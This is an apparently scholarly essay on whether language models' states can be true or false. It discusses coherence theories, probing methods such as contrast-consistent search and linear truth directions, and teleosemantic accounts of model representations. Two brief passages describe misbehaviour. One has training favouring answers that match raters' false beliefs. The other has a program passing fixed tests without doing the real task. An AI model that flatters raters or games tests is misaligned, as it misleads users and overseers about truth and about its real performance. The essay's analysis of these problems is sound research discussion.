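Brandom wants to keep what a community takes to be correct separate from what is correct, but it is disputed whether his theory allows this. Shapiro (2004), in *Brandom on the Normativity of Meaning*, argues that Brandom's inferentialism is hard to reconcile with his own account of how claims can be objective. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* objects to extending the theory to models, arguing that a participant in reasoning needs normative statuses, such as being committed or entitled to a claim, and that current models have none. Models may therefore not count as participants in reasoning, but a sentence can be true even if nobody holds its producer responsible for it.

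In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz argues that words don't work by pointing to things in the world, and that their meaning lies in what they lead to, including further language and coordinated action. This goes further than any inferentialist needs to. He imagines that archaeologists find clay tablets in an unknown script, and somebody then discovers an algorithm that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. He thinks language models have shown that our own language is like this. A model can produce language even though it contains no redness and stores "red" only as a position among other words, near "orange", "blood" and "firetruck".

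But a text can be predictable because of what it describes. Suppose the tablets are tide tables. The right side follows from the left because the sea rises and falls regularly, and a scribe who invented the numbers would have left a different pattern or none. The algorithm would work equally well for someone who had never heard of the sea, so its success can't show that the tablets aren't about the sea. In a comment summarising the essay, a reader named John Bishop says that Barenholtz counts perceptual confirmation among the things a statement can generate. If so, part of the meaning of "There is a chair in the living room" is what people see when they go and look, so meaning again depends on something outside language.

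The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi has suggested that a language model, having no access to the outside world, builds a coherent internal whole that is "not the world as such but a world". One might then say that the model's sentences are true in that world. Denson replies in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* that it makes little sense to credit the machine with a separate world, and that its words are about the one we all share. He takes this argument from Davidson, who held that an utterance's truth depends only on what its words mean and how the world is arranged. If the model's word "apples" means apples, its sentence is true only if it is right about apples.

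### Why Davidson thought coherent beliefs are mostly true

Davidson gives a better reason to connect coherence with truth in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983). He admits that a consistent set of sentences can include false ones, since one consistent set can contain a sentence and another its negation. His claim is about beliefs rather than sentences. He says that most of the beliefs in a coherent total set must be true, though any particular belief may be false.

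Davidson needs an argument for this because he thinks only a belief can be a reason for another belief. When someone sees a green light flash, her sensation causes her to believe that a light is flashing. According to Davidson, the sensation is evidence for her only if she also believes she is having it, which is another belief. Nobody can step outside all her beliefs and compare them with the world. A sceptic will then ask why her beliefs couldn't all fit together and yet all be false.

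Davidson answers by considering how anyone could find out what another person believes. A linguist studying a language nobody has translated might notice that a man agrees to the sentence "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She doesn't know what the sentence means or what he believes, and she can't work out either without the other. She has to assume that the sentence is about what regularly causes him to agree to it, so she translates it as "There's a rabbit." This translation makes his belief true in ordinary cases. She will later find that he is wrong about some things, but she can identify those mistakes only because she has understood enough of the other things he says.

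The linguist and the man might share the same mistakes, so Davidson imagines an interpreter who uses the linguist's method but knows everything about the world. She too would match the man's simplest sentences with their usual causes and find him mostly right, and she would not be mistaken about the causes. Davidson concludes that beliefs are by nature mostly true, so a belief that fits with many other beliefs is likely to be true.

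The argument doesn't transfer easily to a model trained only on text. As Davidson says, the method applies directly only to sentences that a speaker accepts or rejects as the scene changes, such as "There's a rabbit." Other sentences get their meaning through their connections with these. A base model never has a rabbit in front of it. It regularly produces "There's a rabbit" in response to earlier text, such as a story that has just mentioned a burrow. An interpreter who applied Davidson's rule strictly would find the model largely right, but only by taking its sentences to be about text instead of things like rabbits.

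The chains of use that connect words with things, such as "Peano" with Peano, may determine what a model's sentences are about without giving any assurance that most of them are true. Davidson notes that his theory has little in common with Kripke's and Putnam's causal theories of reference, which allow speakers to be ignorant of the causal relations that fix what their words refer to. He points out that this increases the chance of systematic error.

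Davidson later stopped calling his view a coherence theory. In 1987 he reported a bargain with the philosopher Richard Rorty, in which he would drop the labels "coherence theory" and "correspondence theory" if Rorty dropped the pragmatist theory of truth. The change suits his argument that coherence is a sign of truth because of what causes beliefs.

### 1,024 consistent stories

Consistency alone does very little to single out the truth. For example, if ten sentences are logically independent, like "Anna owns a bicycle" and "It rained in Lima on Tuesday", there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label them true or false. Only one of these is correct, but all of them are consistent, including the one that gets every sentence wrong.

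Real sentences are often logically related, which reduces the number of consistent truth assignments. Suppose the ten sentences form five pairs, and in each pair the first sentence entails the second, as "Anna owns a red bicycle" entails "Anna owns a bicycle". Each pair then has three consistent assignments instead of four, because the first sentence can't be true while the second is false. That leaves 3⁵ = 243 consistent assignments for the ten sentences, of which 242 contain at least one mistake. Further connections would exclude more of them, but logic alone can't determine whether Anna owns a bicycle.

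Mathematics might seem to be an exception, since mathematicians settle questions by proof and don't have to look at anything. But even there a consistent theory can contain a falsehood. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The claim that it is consistent, written Con(PA), can itself be stated in the language of arithmetic, because one can code proofs as numbers. Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, it can't prove Con(PA). It follows that one can add the opposite claim to the axioms without causing a contradiction:

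PA + ¬Con(PA)

Gödel showed that if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it can't prove Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, adding ¬Con(PA) to it can't produce a contradiction, because a contradiction would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA. The enlarged theory is then consistent, even though it includes the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

It may seem strange that the enlarged theory never contradicts itself. It adds to PA the claim that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, yet both PA and the enlarged theory can prove, for any particular number, that it codes no such proof. These results don't contradict the added claim, because a proof has only finitely many steps and can't go through all the numbers one at a time.

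The arithmetic example refutes only the view that consistency is enough. Coherence theorists require a system to be comprehensive and mutually supporting, and they can fairly reply that a theory hardly qualifies if it contains both the axioms of PA and a statement that those axioms are inconsistent. However, a well-made conspiracy theory can meet both requirements. It explains why the photographs are fake, why the witnesses lied and why the experts keep quiet, and each explanation makes the others more plausible. Rejecting it requires some reason to think that the photographs and the witnesses are connected with what happened.

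### Searching for truth inside a model

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to find a model's representation of truth by using consistency alone. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They took yes-or-no questions and wrote two versions of each, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". They recorded the model's internal activity on both versions and trained a probe, p, to turn each recording into a number between 0 and 1. The aim was for this number to be the probability that the answer was correct, but nobody gave the probe any correct answers. Training only pushed it to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

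L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could meet this condition by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises it unless one of the numbers is close to zero.

| p(x⁺), "Yes" | p(x⁻), "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
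| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues also adjusted the recordings so that the probe couldn't simply detect whether a text ended in "Yes" or "No". Across six models and ten datasets, the probes reached an average accuracy of about 71% without using any labelled examples, compared with about 67% for the models' own answers.

In the last two rows of the table, a probe that calls "Yes" certainly right and a probe that calls it certainly wrong both have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues could flip all of a probe's answers together, and in their tests they counted whichever labelling was more accurate. But the loss would also be zero if the probe were right about some questions and wrong about others. For ten questions, 1,024 different sets of answers would have a loss of zero.

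Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved the general point in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, equal to 1 or 0, and let the probe give h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version. The first term is h − (1 − (1 − h)), which is 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The feature could be whether the question mentions a fruit, since the two terms require only that the probe's output flip between a statement and its negation.

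A defender of the method can say that this proof covers too much. A simple probe can't compute just any feature, only one that stands out in the model's activity, and the method will work if truth stands out more than its rivals. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does. In one experiment they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, and the probes often learned to sort the reviews by the added word instead of by whether the review was positive. In another, they added a character called Alice who gave her opinion of whether a review was positive, and the probes picked up what Alice thought. Both results have a perfectly consistent probe reporting something other than the right answer. When contrast-consistent search does find truth, it is because truth happened to be prominent in the model's activity, and one needs some other evidence to know that it was. (Researchers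 can train a probe on statements they have already marked true or false, but then they are no longer relying on consistency.)

### Ten witnesses and ten copies

The best reply on behalf of consistency comes from courtrooms. Suppose the question is whether a car was blue, and before hearing anyone, the jury thinks the chances are even. Ten witnesses who haven't spoken to one another each say that it was. Each is right only 60% of the time. A witness with that record is 1.5 times as likely to say "blue" if the car was blue as if it wasn't, because 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the witnesses are independent, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so that after ten reports the odds are

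(0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 to 1

and the probability that the car was blue is about 0.98. Ten poor witnesses have together produced something close to certainty, and nobody had to check their reports against the car.

Now suppose only one witness saw the car and the other nine are repeating what she told them. All ten still agree, but the nine repetitions add no evidence, so the probability is only 0.6.

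| Ten witnesses who agree | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 0.98 |
| Nine repeating one, who is right 60% of the time | 0.60 |
| Independent, each right 50% of the time | 0.50 |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 0.02 |

If the witnesses were guessing, their agreement gives the jury no evidence about the car, even if they guessed independently. If they tend to be wrong, their independent agreement is evidence for the opposite of what they say. Agreement only strengthens whatever evidence the individual reports already provide. In the same way, agreement among texts is evidence only because some of the writers observed or measured the facts, or heard about them from someone who had.

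The effect is stronger when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a house number is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 101, and each witness is right only 10% of the time. Wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 100 numbers. If three witnesses independently say 47, the probability that the number is 47 is about 93%, because three independent errors would rarely match. This may help explain why Krestnikov's models favoured correct solutions over random mistakes, but mostly not over a single false rule.

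Popular falsehoods are more like a false rule than like random mistakes. Most people who have written that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon got it from somebody else. Ten thousand repetitions of one traveller's mistake are no better evidence than the original, but every repetition left in the training data affects training. Developers remove many duplicate documents, which helps with exact copies but much less with a falsehood that people have put in their own words.

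A careful reader can consider whether texts that agree are independent, rather than just count them. Scholars who compare old manuscripts identify copies by their shared errors, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. A language model could learn to use similar patterns in its training text to give less weight to claims that seem to have one origin. But even independent texts may have authors who were not in a position to know the facts. Other texts can provide evidence about whether an author was, for instance by reporting that the author had been to the Moon, but they help only if someone in the chain of reports had access to the facts.

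### Whether more consistent models are more accurate

A model that answers every question correctly never contradicts itself, because true statements can't contradict one another. If a model gets 2% of the questions wrong in each of three groups, and the questions are combined into related sets of three, one from each group, at most 6% of the sets can contain a contradiction. Consistency doesn't similarly guarantee accuracy, so when researchers find that more accurate models are also more consistent, they can't conclude that the consistency produces the accuracy.

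Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, measured both the accuracy and the coherence of language models. They used sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". A model counted as coherent on a set if it accepted all three, and as incoherent if it accepted the first two and rejected the third. If it didn't accept the first two, the set didn't count. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which newer models have long since replaced, and found no clear trend. Larger models tended to do somewhat better, but Claude-instant-1.2 was an exception, scoring highest on both measures. Instruction training made no difference to either score in the Mistral models.

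Their measure also shows how easily a system can be coherent. A program that answered "Yes" to every question would get a perfect score. So would a model whose answers were that birds have fur, that a blackbird is a bird, and that blackbirds have fur.

Forecasting is a more demanding test, since nobody has the answers yet. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it won't, someone who sells it both bets at those prices collects 1.2 for every 1 she has to pay out. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the size of such guaranteed profits and found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones. A consistency check can therefore help people choose between forecasters before the events happen. But making one forecaster more consistent wouldn't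 necessarily make it more accurate. The forecaster in the example could change its predictions to 90% and 10%, or to 10% and 90%, and pass the check either way.

Using agreement among a model's answers raised accuracy in one well-known case. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models work through each problem many times, with some randomness in the steps, and took the most common final answer. They reported a gain of 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. This probably works because slips in arithmetic can lead to many different wrong answers, while the right answer recurs. But when a model has learned a popular misconception, its attempts will tend to repeat it, and a majority vote will make the error look more secure.

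Consistency can even make a model less accurate. Ward and colleagues also studied how a model's truthfulness changes during a conversation. In some settings it stayed about the same, but in others the model mirrored its earlier behaviour, so false answers at the start led to more false answers later. A model in that state is consistent because it keeps giving false answers, and it would have to break with its earlier answers to start telling the truth.

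## The case that training makes a model's states answer to the world

Training that rewards correct answers holds a model to a standard outside its own answers, because whether an answer about Paris is correct depends on Paris. Comparing the model's answers with one another can't show which of two conflicting answers is wrong. Some philosophers argue that rewarding correct answers also gives certain internal states the function of representing the world, so that a state that misrepresents the world is defective, as a false belief is. If they are right, a model can have truth-governed states without meeting Cantwell Smith's demand that error matter to it.

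### How a state can have a job

Deer tracks in the snow carry information about deer, but if someone presses a carved hoof into the snow, the snow hasn't made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a similar problem for symbols in the head. If dogs usually cause a certain symbol, we would like it to mean dogs, but a blow to the head might cause it too. If the symbol stood for anything that could cause it, it could never be wrong.

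Many philosophers try to solve this problem with the biological idea of a function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping. In Karen Neander's version of this idea, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises it, a device has the function of producing an effect if selection favoured it for producing that effect. A heart that stops pumping is therefore defective even if nobody notices.

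The same idea applies to states that carry information. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges. Evolution kept them because animals used their activity to locate edges and get around. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene, even if nobody interprets its activity. Philosophers call this approach teleosemantics.

Teleosemantics distinguishes correctness from usefulness. An animal may be safer with a predator detector that gives many false alarms than with one that misses a single predator, but each false alarm is still wrong about whether a predator is there. So a state whose function is to carry information can be incorrect without doing harm, just as a false belief can. But a neuron that detects edges has this kind of function without believing anything, so a theory of belief has to add something.

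### Predicting text and describing the world

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply teleosemantics to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The published version (2026) gives two conditions for a model's states to be about the world, regardless of how human readers interpret its output. The states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

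Mollo and Millière think models meet the first condition easily, because people who live in the world wrote the training text. The text links models to the world only indirectly, but people can think about enriched uranium even though most of them have only indirect links to it.

The second condition is harder to meet. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. A state that leads a base model to give the Great Wall falsehood a probability of 0.7 may be performing the function that training selected it for. Mollo and Millière therefore look for a further function that a model performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately.

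They find the clearest case in post-training. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and less falsehood. A training program then raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the other. Over many rounds, this strengthens whichever internal states help the model produce true answers. Those states persist because they carry information about the world, so carrying it becomes their function. They can have this function even if the model is sometimes wrong. If it still says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, some state has failed to perform its function.

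Grindrod objects that pre-training produces most of what makes models impressive, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure determined whether their states are about the world. Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and representing the world are separate matters, since many simple animals have states that represent the world but do nothing impressive with them.

Their reply is sound, but it leaves open how post-training could give a new function to states that pre-training had already built. Feathers offer a biological model. They probably kept dinosaurs warm before any dinosaur flew, and selection for flight later gave them another function.

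Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model that represents the situation itself can predict many descriptions efficiently. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that correspond to the position on the board. When researchers altered those states to represent one piece as the opposite color, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered position.

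This is good evidence that the model represents the board, but it doesn't show that pre-training can set a standard of truth. In Othello, the list of moves fixes the position, so a state can't be right about what the transcript implies and wrong about the board. Texts about the Great Wall can be wrong, and then a state that predicts them well will differ from one that represents the wall correctly. Mollo and Millière limit their claim to restricted domains such as games, which seems right.

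Their reliance on history has a strange consequence. Suppose a programmer fills a new model with random parameters that happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot. The two models would give the same answers to every question, but Mollo and Millière accept that the copy's states would represent nothing, because no selection produced them, although a little further training would soon change that. This may be no odder than calling a banknote forged when it matches a real one atom for atom. But it means that nobody could discover whether a model has truth-governed states, in this sense, just by testing its answers or inspecting its parameters.

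Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not claiming that models understand language or have "any conception of truth or falsity". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that some of a model's errors would then count as errors about the world by the standard of its own states, not only by that of its readers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the link between representations and things is the only kind of grounding relevant here, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

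### When a representation is a belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational*, take up a question that Mollo and Millière leave open. They grant that models have internal states that represent the world and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Their test is whether a state is truth-governed, meaning that being false is enough to make it defective. This is true of beliefs but not of daydreams.

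Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models have no beliefs by this test. Training adjusts a base model's states to help it predict text, so a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. This holds even if the model builds an internal picture of the world to help with prediction, because a simplified, false picture might predict the text better than an accurate one, in which case it would not be defective.

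The argument doesn't apply to every model, and they describe three ways in which truth could become part of the standard. Human feedback can reward truthful answers. A camera can make a model's states respond to what is in front of the camera, much as our perceptions affect our beliefs. Or developers can train a model on text that they chose because it was true. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, because a state's function depends on what the state is supposed to do, not on what it does by luck.

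They say only that such models "might well have beliefs", and they admit that it is unclear exactly what would make truth the standard for a state.

### Which models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues use this account to explain when a model's contradictions count against it. They contrast a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply, with a person, who falls short of those standards by holding contradictory beliefs. People ought to avoid contradictions because they are trying to represent a world that contains none. A base model learns from text that is full of contradictions, so demanding coherence from it would go against its task. But if training has given a model's states the aim of being true, then when those states contradict each other, at least one must be false and so fail in that aim.

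They extend the argument to degrees of belief, or credences. A model gives probabilities to tokens, not to claims, so they propose a way to get from one to the other. One asks the model whether p is the case, adds up the probabilities of all the ways it could agree, as(p), and does the same for all the ways it could disagree, ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

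If a model has a 60% chance of agreeing with a claim, a 20% chance of disagreeing and a 20% chance of avoiding the question, its credence in the claim is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues note that this calculation works only for models that don't lie, since it takes their answers at face value.

A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a true claim and to 0 for a false one. One can measure inaccuracy by squaring the distance for each claim and adding up the results, which gives the Brier score. Take a model with a credence of 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.6 that it won't. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so its score is

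(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52

whatever happens to the bill. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the score would be 0.50, again whatever happens. The coherent credences are certain to be more accurate. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that credences that break the rules of probability can always be improved in this way. Anything that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent, but a model that aims only to match contradictory text doesn't.

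Testing whether a chatbot meets this standard is hard because most chatbots have had both kinds of training. If one contradicts itself, it may have failed to be truthful, or it may just be reproducing its training text accurately. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on text in which researchers control the number of contradictions. In related work, they found that models trained on more incoherent text had more incoherent probabilities. They count this largely in favour of rational norms having an effect, but a model that only matched its text would show the same pattern.

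### The whole hog

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think such caution is unnecessary. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, knowledge, desires and plans. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly, rather than from a theory of content or the details of training.

Cappelen and Dever infer the other mental states through a series of links. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions require intentions, and intentions come with goals. They say it is reasonable to rely on these links, as teachers do when they set an exam to find out what students know, but don't claim that the links hold by definition. Someone who accepts that ChatGPT answers questions but denies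 that it knows anything has to explain why its answers are reliably right.

Most objections to Cappelen and Dever's conclusion are that models lack something a thinker needs, such as a body, a stake in anything or a concept of truth. Cappelen and Dever sometimes reply that a thinker doesn't need it, since it can't be necessary if some people can think without it. At other times they reply that a model has it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form.

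Cappelen and Dever also use their evidence that ChatGPT answers questions to reject objections that it lacks what answering requires. Suppose a detective has a signed confession that Smith shot Jones, and somebody objects that the killer must have owned a gun, which Smith probably didn't. If the objection rests only on statistics about gun ownership, the detective should conclude that Smith owned a gun. Similarly, if answering questions requires a concept of truth, Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT has one, because they are more confident that it answers questions than that it lacks the concept.

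This is a legitimate way to argue, but its force depends on how secure the starting point is. Cantwell Smith would say that the model only appears to answer, because nothing in the computer's operation distinguishes Paris from a description of Paris. The links are also less secure for models than for students. We have learned from people that correct answers usually come with beliefs, and a system that acquired its answers very differently may be an exception. Correct answers can also be explained without belief, since an accurate encyclopedia is consistently right and has no beliefs.

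Cappelen and Dever offer a second defence. If deflationists are right about truth, having the concept takes very little, perhaps only treating "'Snow is white' is true" as equivalent to "Snow is white", and ChatGPT can do that. This shows that it can use the word "true", but not that it grasps truth in Smith's sense, which also requires treating a claim's correctness as dependent on how the world is.

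Cappelen and Dever also argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. The millions of people who wrote its training text mostly intended to say true things. Those intentions made the text largely true, which in turn led to a model that mostly produces truths. Training also keeps parameters that score well and changes those that score badly, as evolution keeps useful traits. Cappelen and Dever think it would be prejudice to say that evolution can create aims but training can't.

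That comparison supports their conclusion less than it seems to. A trait gets its function from what selection rewarded, and pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether they were right or wrong. The writers' intentions help explain why most of the text is true, but training never scores a prediction by those intentions. Hofweber and colleagues would say that it isn't enough for the text to be true for this reason, since nobody selected it for its truth. Their argument from feedback is better, because the reward in that case is supposed to depend on truth.

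Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argue that models have internal representations according to several leading theories, including teleosemantics. But beliefs and desires also have to guide action in a stable way, and they find the evidence that models meet this requirement inconclusive. The requirement matters here because a state could have the function of representing Paris correctly and still affect only one kind of answer, whereas someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France relies on that belief both when she books a train and when she takes a quiz.

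### Whether error has to matter to anyone

Mollo and Millière hold that a standard of correctness can apply to a state because of its history, as do Hofweber and colleagues. Cantwell Smith held that a system has a standard of its own only if it cares whether it is right, so on his view a trained model, like the adding machine, has none.

His defenders can point out that the heart is a misleading comparison, because an animal suffers or dies when its heart fails, but nothing happens to a chatbot when it is wrong about the Great Wall. Engineers also tune oven temperature controllers until they work well. In a comment on Mollo and Millière's post about their paper, Wojciech Kryszak asks how this differs from fine-tuning a model, since people judge the success in both cases. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue along similar lines that models can't make assertions. As Cappelen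 and Dever report their reasoning, a speaker who asserts something must be open to sanction, and nothing can be a sanction for a system that has no interests.

A defender of functions can accept the comparison with the oven. The controller may contain a state that is supposed to match the temperature and is wrong when it doesn't. That error is about the temperature, even though the state does only one simple thing and so isn't a belief. The defender can add that a standard may come from other people without being about them. A pupil may learn the date of a battle only because her teacher rewards correct answers. If the teacher has the date wrong, the pupil's belief is false, even though her answer earns full marks.

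Smith could answer that the pupil can later discover the teacher's mistake and trust the history books instead, and that the standard is then the pupil's own. This describes well what a grasp of truth adds, but it doesn't show that the pupil's earlier belief was neither true nor false.

Function and stakes nearly always occur together in animals, so familiar cases don't settle whether function alone is enough for a representation to be wrong. A dog's perceptions have functions, and the dog also has a life that can go badly. Language models are unusual because they may have complex representations with functions but nothing at stake. Smith needs an argument that such representations can't be wrong in their own right, and the functional account at least explains how they could be.

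### Truth or the raters' approval

The functional account has its own problem, because human feedback rewards what raters believe. If raters judge answers to 1,000 questions and are mistaken about 50 of them, they will approve 950 answers from a model that always gives the true answer and all 1,000 from a model that always gives the answer they believe. If a state's function is whatever earned it the reward, the states that such training favours function to track the raters' opinions.

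Hofweber and colleagues raise this worry themselves but don't resolve it. In Mollo and Millière's example, the judges rank answers "solely" by truthfulness, but the training program receives only the judges' choices. It can't distinguish a choice based on the facts from one based on a shared misconception.

One reply is that the raters' opinions are usually right because the facts shape them. Developers want knowledgeable raters, so truth partly explains the pattern of their feedback. This helps, but the states' function could still be to track either truth or the raters' approval. Philosophers have long had the same problem with frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. Most of those things are flies, so it is hard to say whether a frog's visual system represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided when a theory of content is supposed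 to help explain behaviour. For a model, though, the choice affects the explanation. Telling raters something false that they already believe is a success if the function is to track approval, but a failure if it is to track truth.

Hofweber and colleagues also observe that people face a version of this problem, since perception may connect us only with how things appear. But a person can often check one appearance against another or test it by acting. Training on feedback about a model's answers includes such a check only if a rater has made one.

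### Training that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion

The approval problem is less serious when developers can check results directly. In a January 2025 report on its R1 models, DeepSeek described using fixed rules to reward an experimental version. For mathematics problems with known answers, a program checked whether the model's final answer matched. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge these answers, because a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in such a network.

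A program that fails a test gets no reward, however convincing it looks. If selection can create functions at all, this kind of training is a good candidate for giving a model's states the function of being right about code and numbers. But it rewards passing the tests, which isn't quite the same as being right. If the task is to sort any list and the tests use only three lists, a program that has stored those three answers will pass without being able to sort. Automatic checks also cover only some subjects. A test program can't check whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, so truthfulness about such things still depends largely on text and human judgment, unless what a model learns from checked problems carries over.

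Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a camera could give a model beliefs, but Mollo and Millière argue that pictures and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to answer to the world. CLIP, for example, learned to match photographs with captions. If a photograph of Lyon comes with the caption "Paris", training rewards CLIP for matching them even though the caption is wrong. In an early robot called SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps and other software carried them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's successes and failures gave the language model's states no new functions.

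This changes when the results of actions feed back into training. Looking back at their paper, Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these models on combinations of images, language, and the robot's bodily states and movements, and training keeps some internal states because they help the robot get the right result. If a robot misjudges where a cup is, it will fail to grasp the cup, regardless of what anyone has said about it.

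Tools can affect a model's answers after training has ended. Many deployed systems search the web, run code and store notes for later. Hofweber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that rules for revising beliefs in light of evidence didn't yet apply to language models, because it was unclear what could count as evidence for one. Search results and error messages are now obvious candidates, but when a system uses tools, it is less clear what has the belief. Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the base model, a planning module, or the whole system with its tools and memory.

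Several well-known arguments therefore describe base models better than the systems people use. The octopus receives only messages, whereas a deployed model may also receive a photograph of a coconut. Davidson's triangle lacks a shared object only if the model and the user exchange nothing but words. Giannakidou and Mari's claim that truth, for ChatGPT, could only be what is most common in the data fits the pre-training objective, but not a reward that depends on whether code runs. Hofweber and colleagues limit their own case against belief to models with no further training.

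Smith's argument is different because it never depended on text. The computer in his example was connected to the USB stick and still copied the file to the wrong one. A search tool or a camera gives a model more contact with things, but he would still ask whether the model treats those things as having authority over what it says. Training on checked results doesn't answer that question either, because a state could acquire the function of being right while the model still ignored an error message showing it is wrong.

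## Evidence on whether models represent truth or only what is usually said

If the function of some of a model's states is to represent the world, researchers should be able to find those states and test how accurately they represent it. Researchers look for them in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a text and predicting the next token. The hardest part is showing that a state tracks truth rather than how often people make a claim, because on many topics, such as Paris, most of what people write is true.

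### How a probe works

A transformer computes a list of numbers for every token at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. To train a probe, a researcher gives the model statements known to be true or false and records the list for the last token, usually the full stop, at one layer. At that token, the model can combine information from the whole sentence.

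Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard linear probe. They subtract the average recording from each recording, call the result h, and compute

P(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w · h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until P(true) is as close as possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, while the language model stays the same. The list of weights, w, is the truth direction. Suppose each list had only two numbers and training had produced w = (2, −1). A statement with h = (1.5, 0.5) would score 2.5, which σ turns into a probability of 0.92. One with h = (−1, 0.5) would score −2.5, which gives a probability of 0.08.

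Researchers then test the probe on statements it hasn't seen. Most report AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. A probe that gets 0 also separates the two groups perfectly, but it scores every false statement above every true one.

A probe with thousands of weights might find a pattern where there is none. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using statements about animals. Four kinds of probe all scored 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of the model with random parameters. The pattern therefore comes from pre-training, but these scores don't establish whether it represents truth.

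### Four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which can be met to a degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They reject the argument that a system can't track truth if training only rewards it for predicting text. Our ancestors were selected for reproducing, and people still track the truth about some things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce.

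A probe is accurate if its readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Researchers need settled questions to measure this, and true answers to settled questions tend to have other properties too, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A highly accurate probe may therefore be detecting one of these properties rather than truth.

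Coherence means that a probe's classifications are consistent with each other. If it classifies "Paris is in France" as true, it should classify the negation as false and any paraphrase as true. Coherence isn't enough by itself either. Contrast-consistent search, which searches for consistent classifications, has picked up features that had nothing to do with truth.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading which claims a model represents as true works on every subject, including cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might represent truth differently for each subject, but researchers would then need to know the correct answers on a new subject before they could tell which claims the model represents as true.

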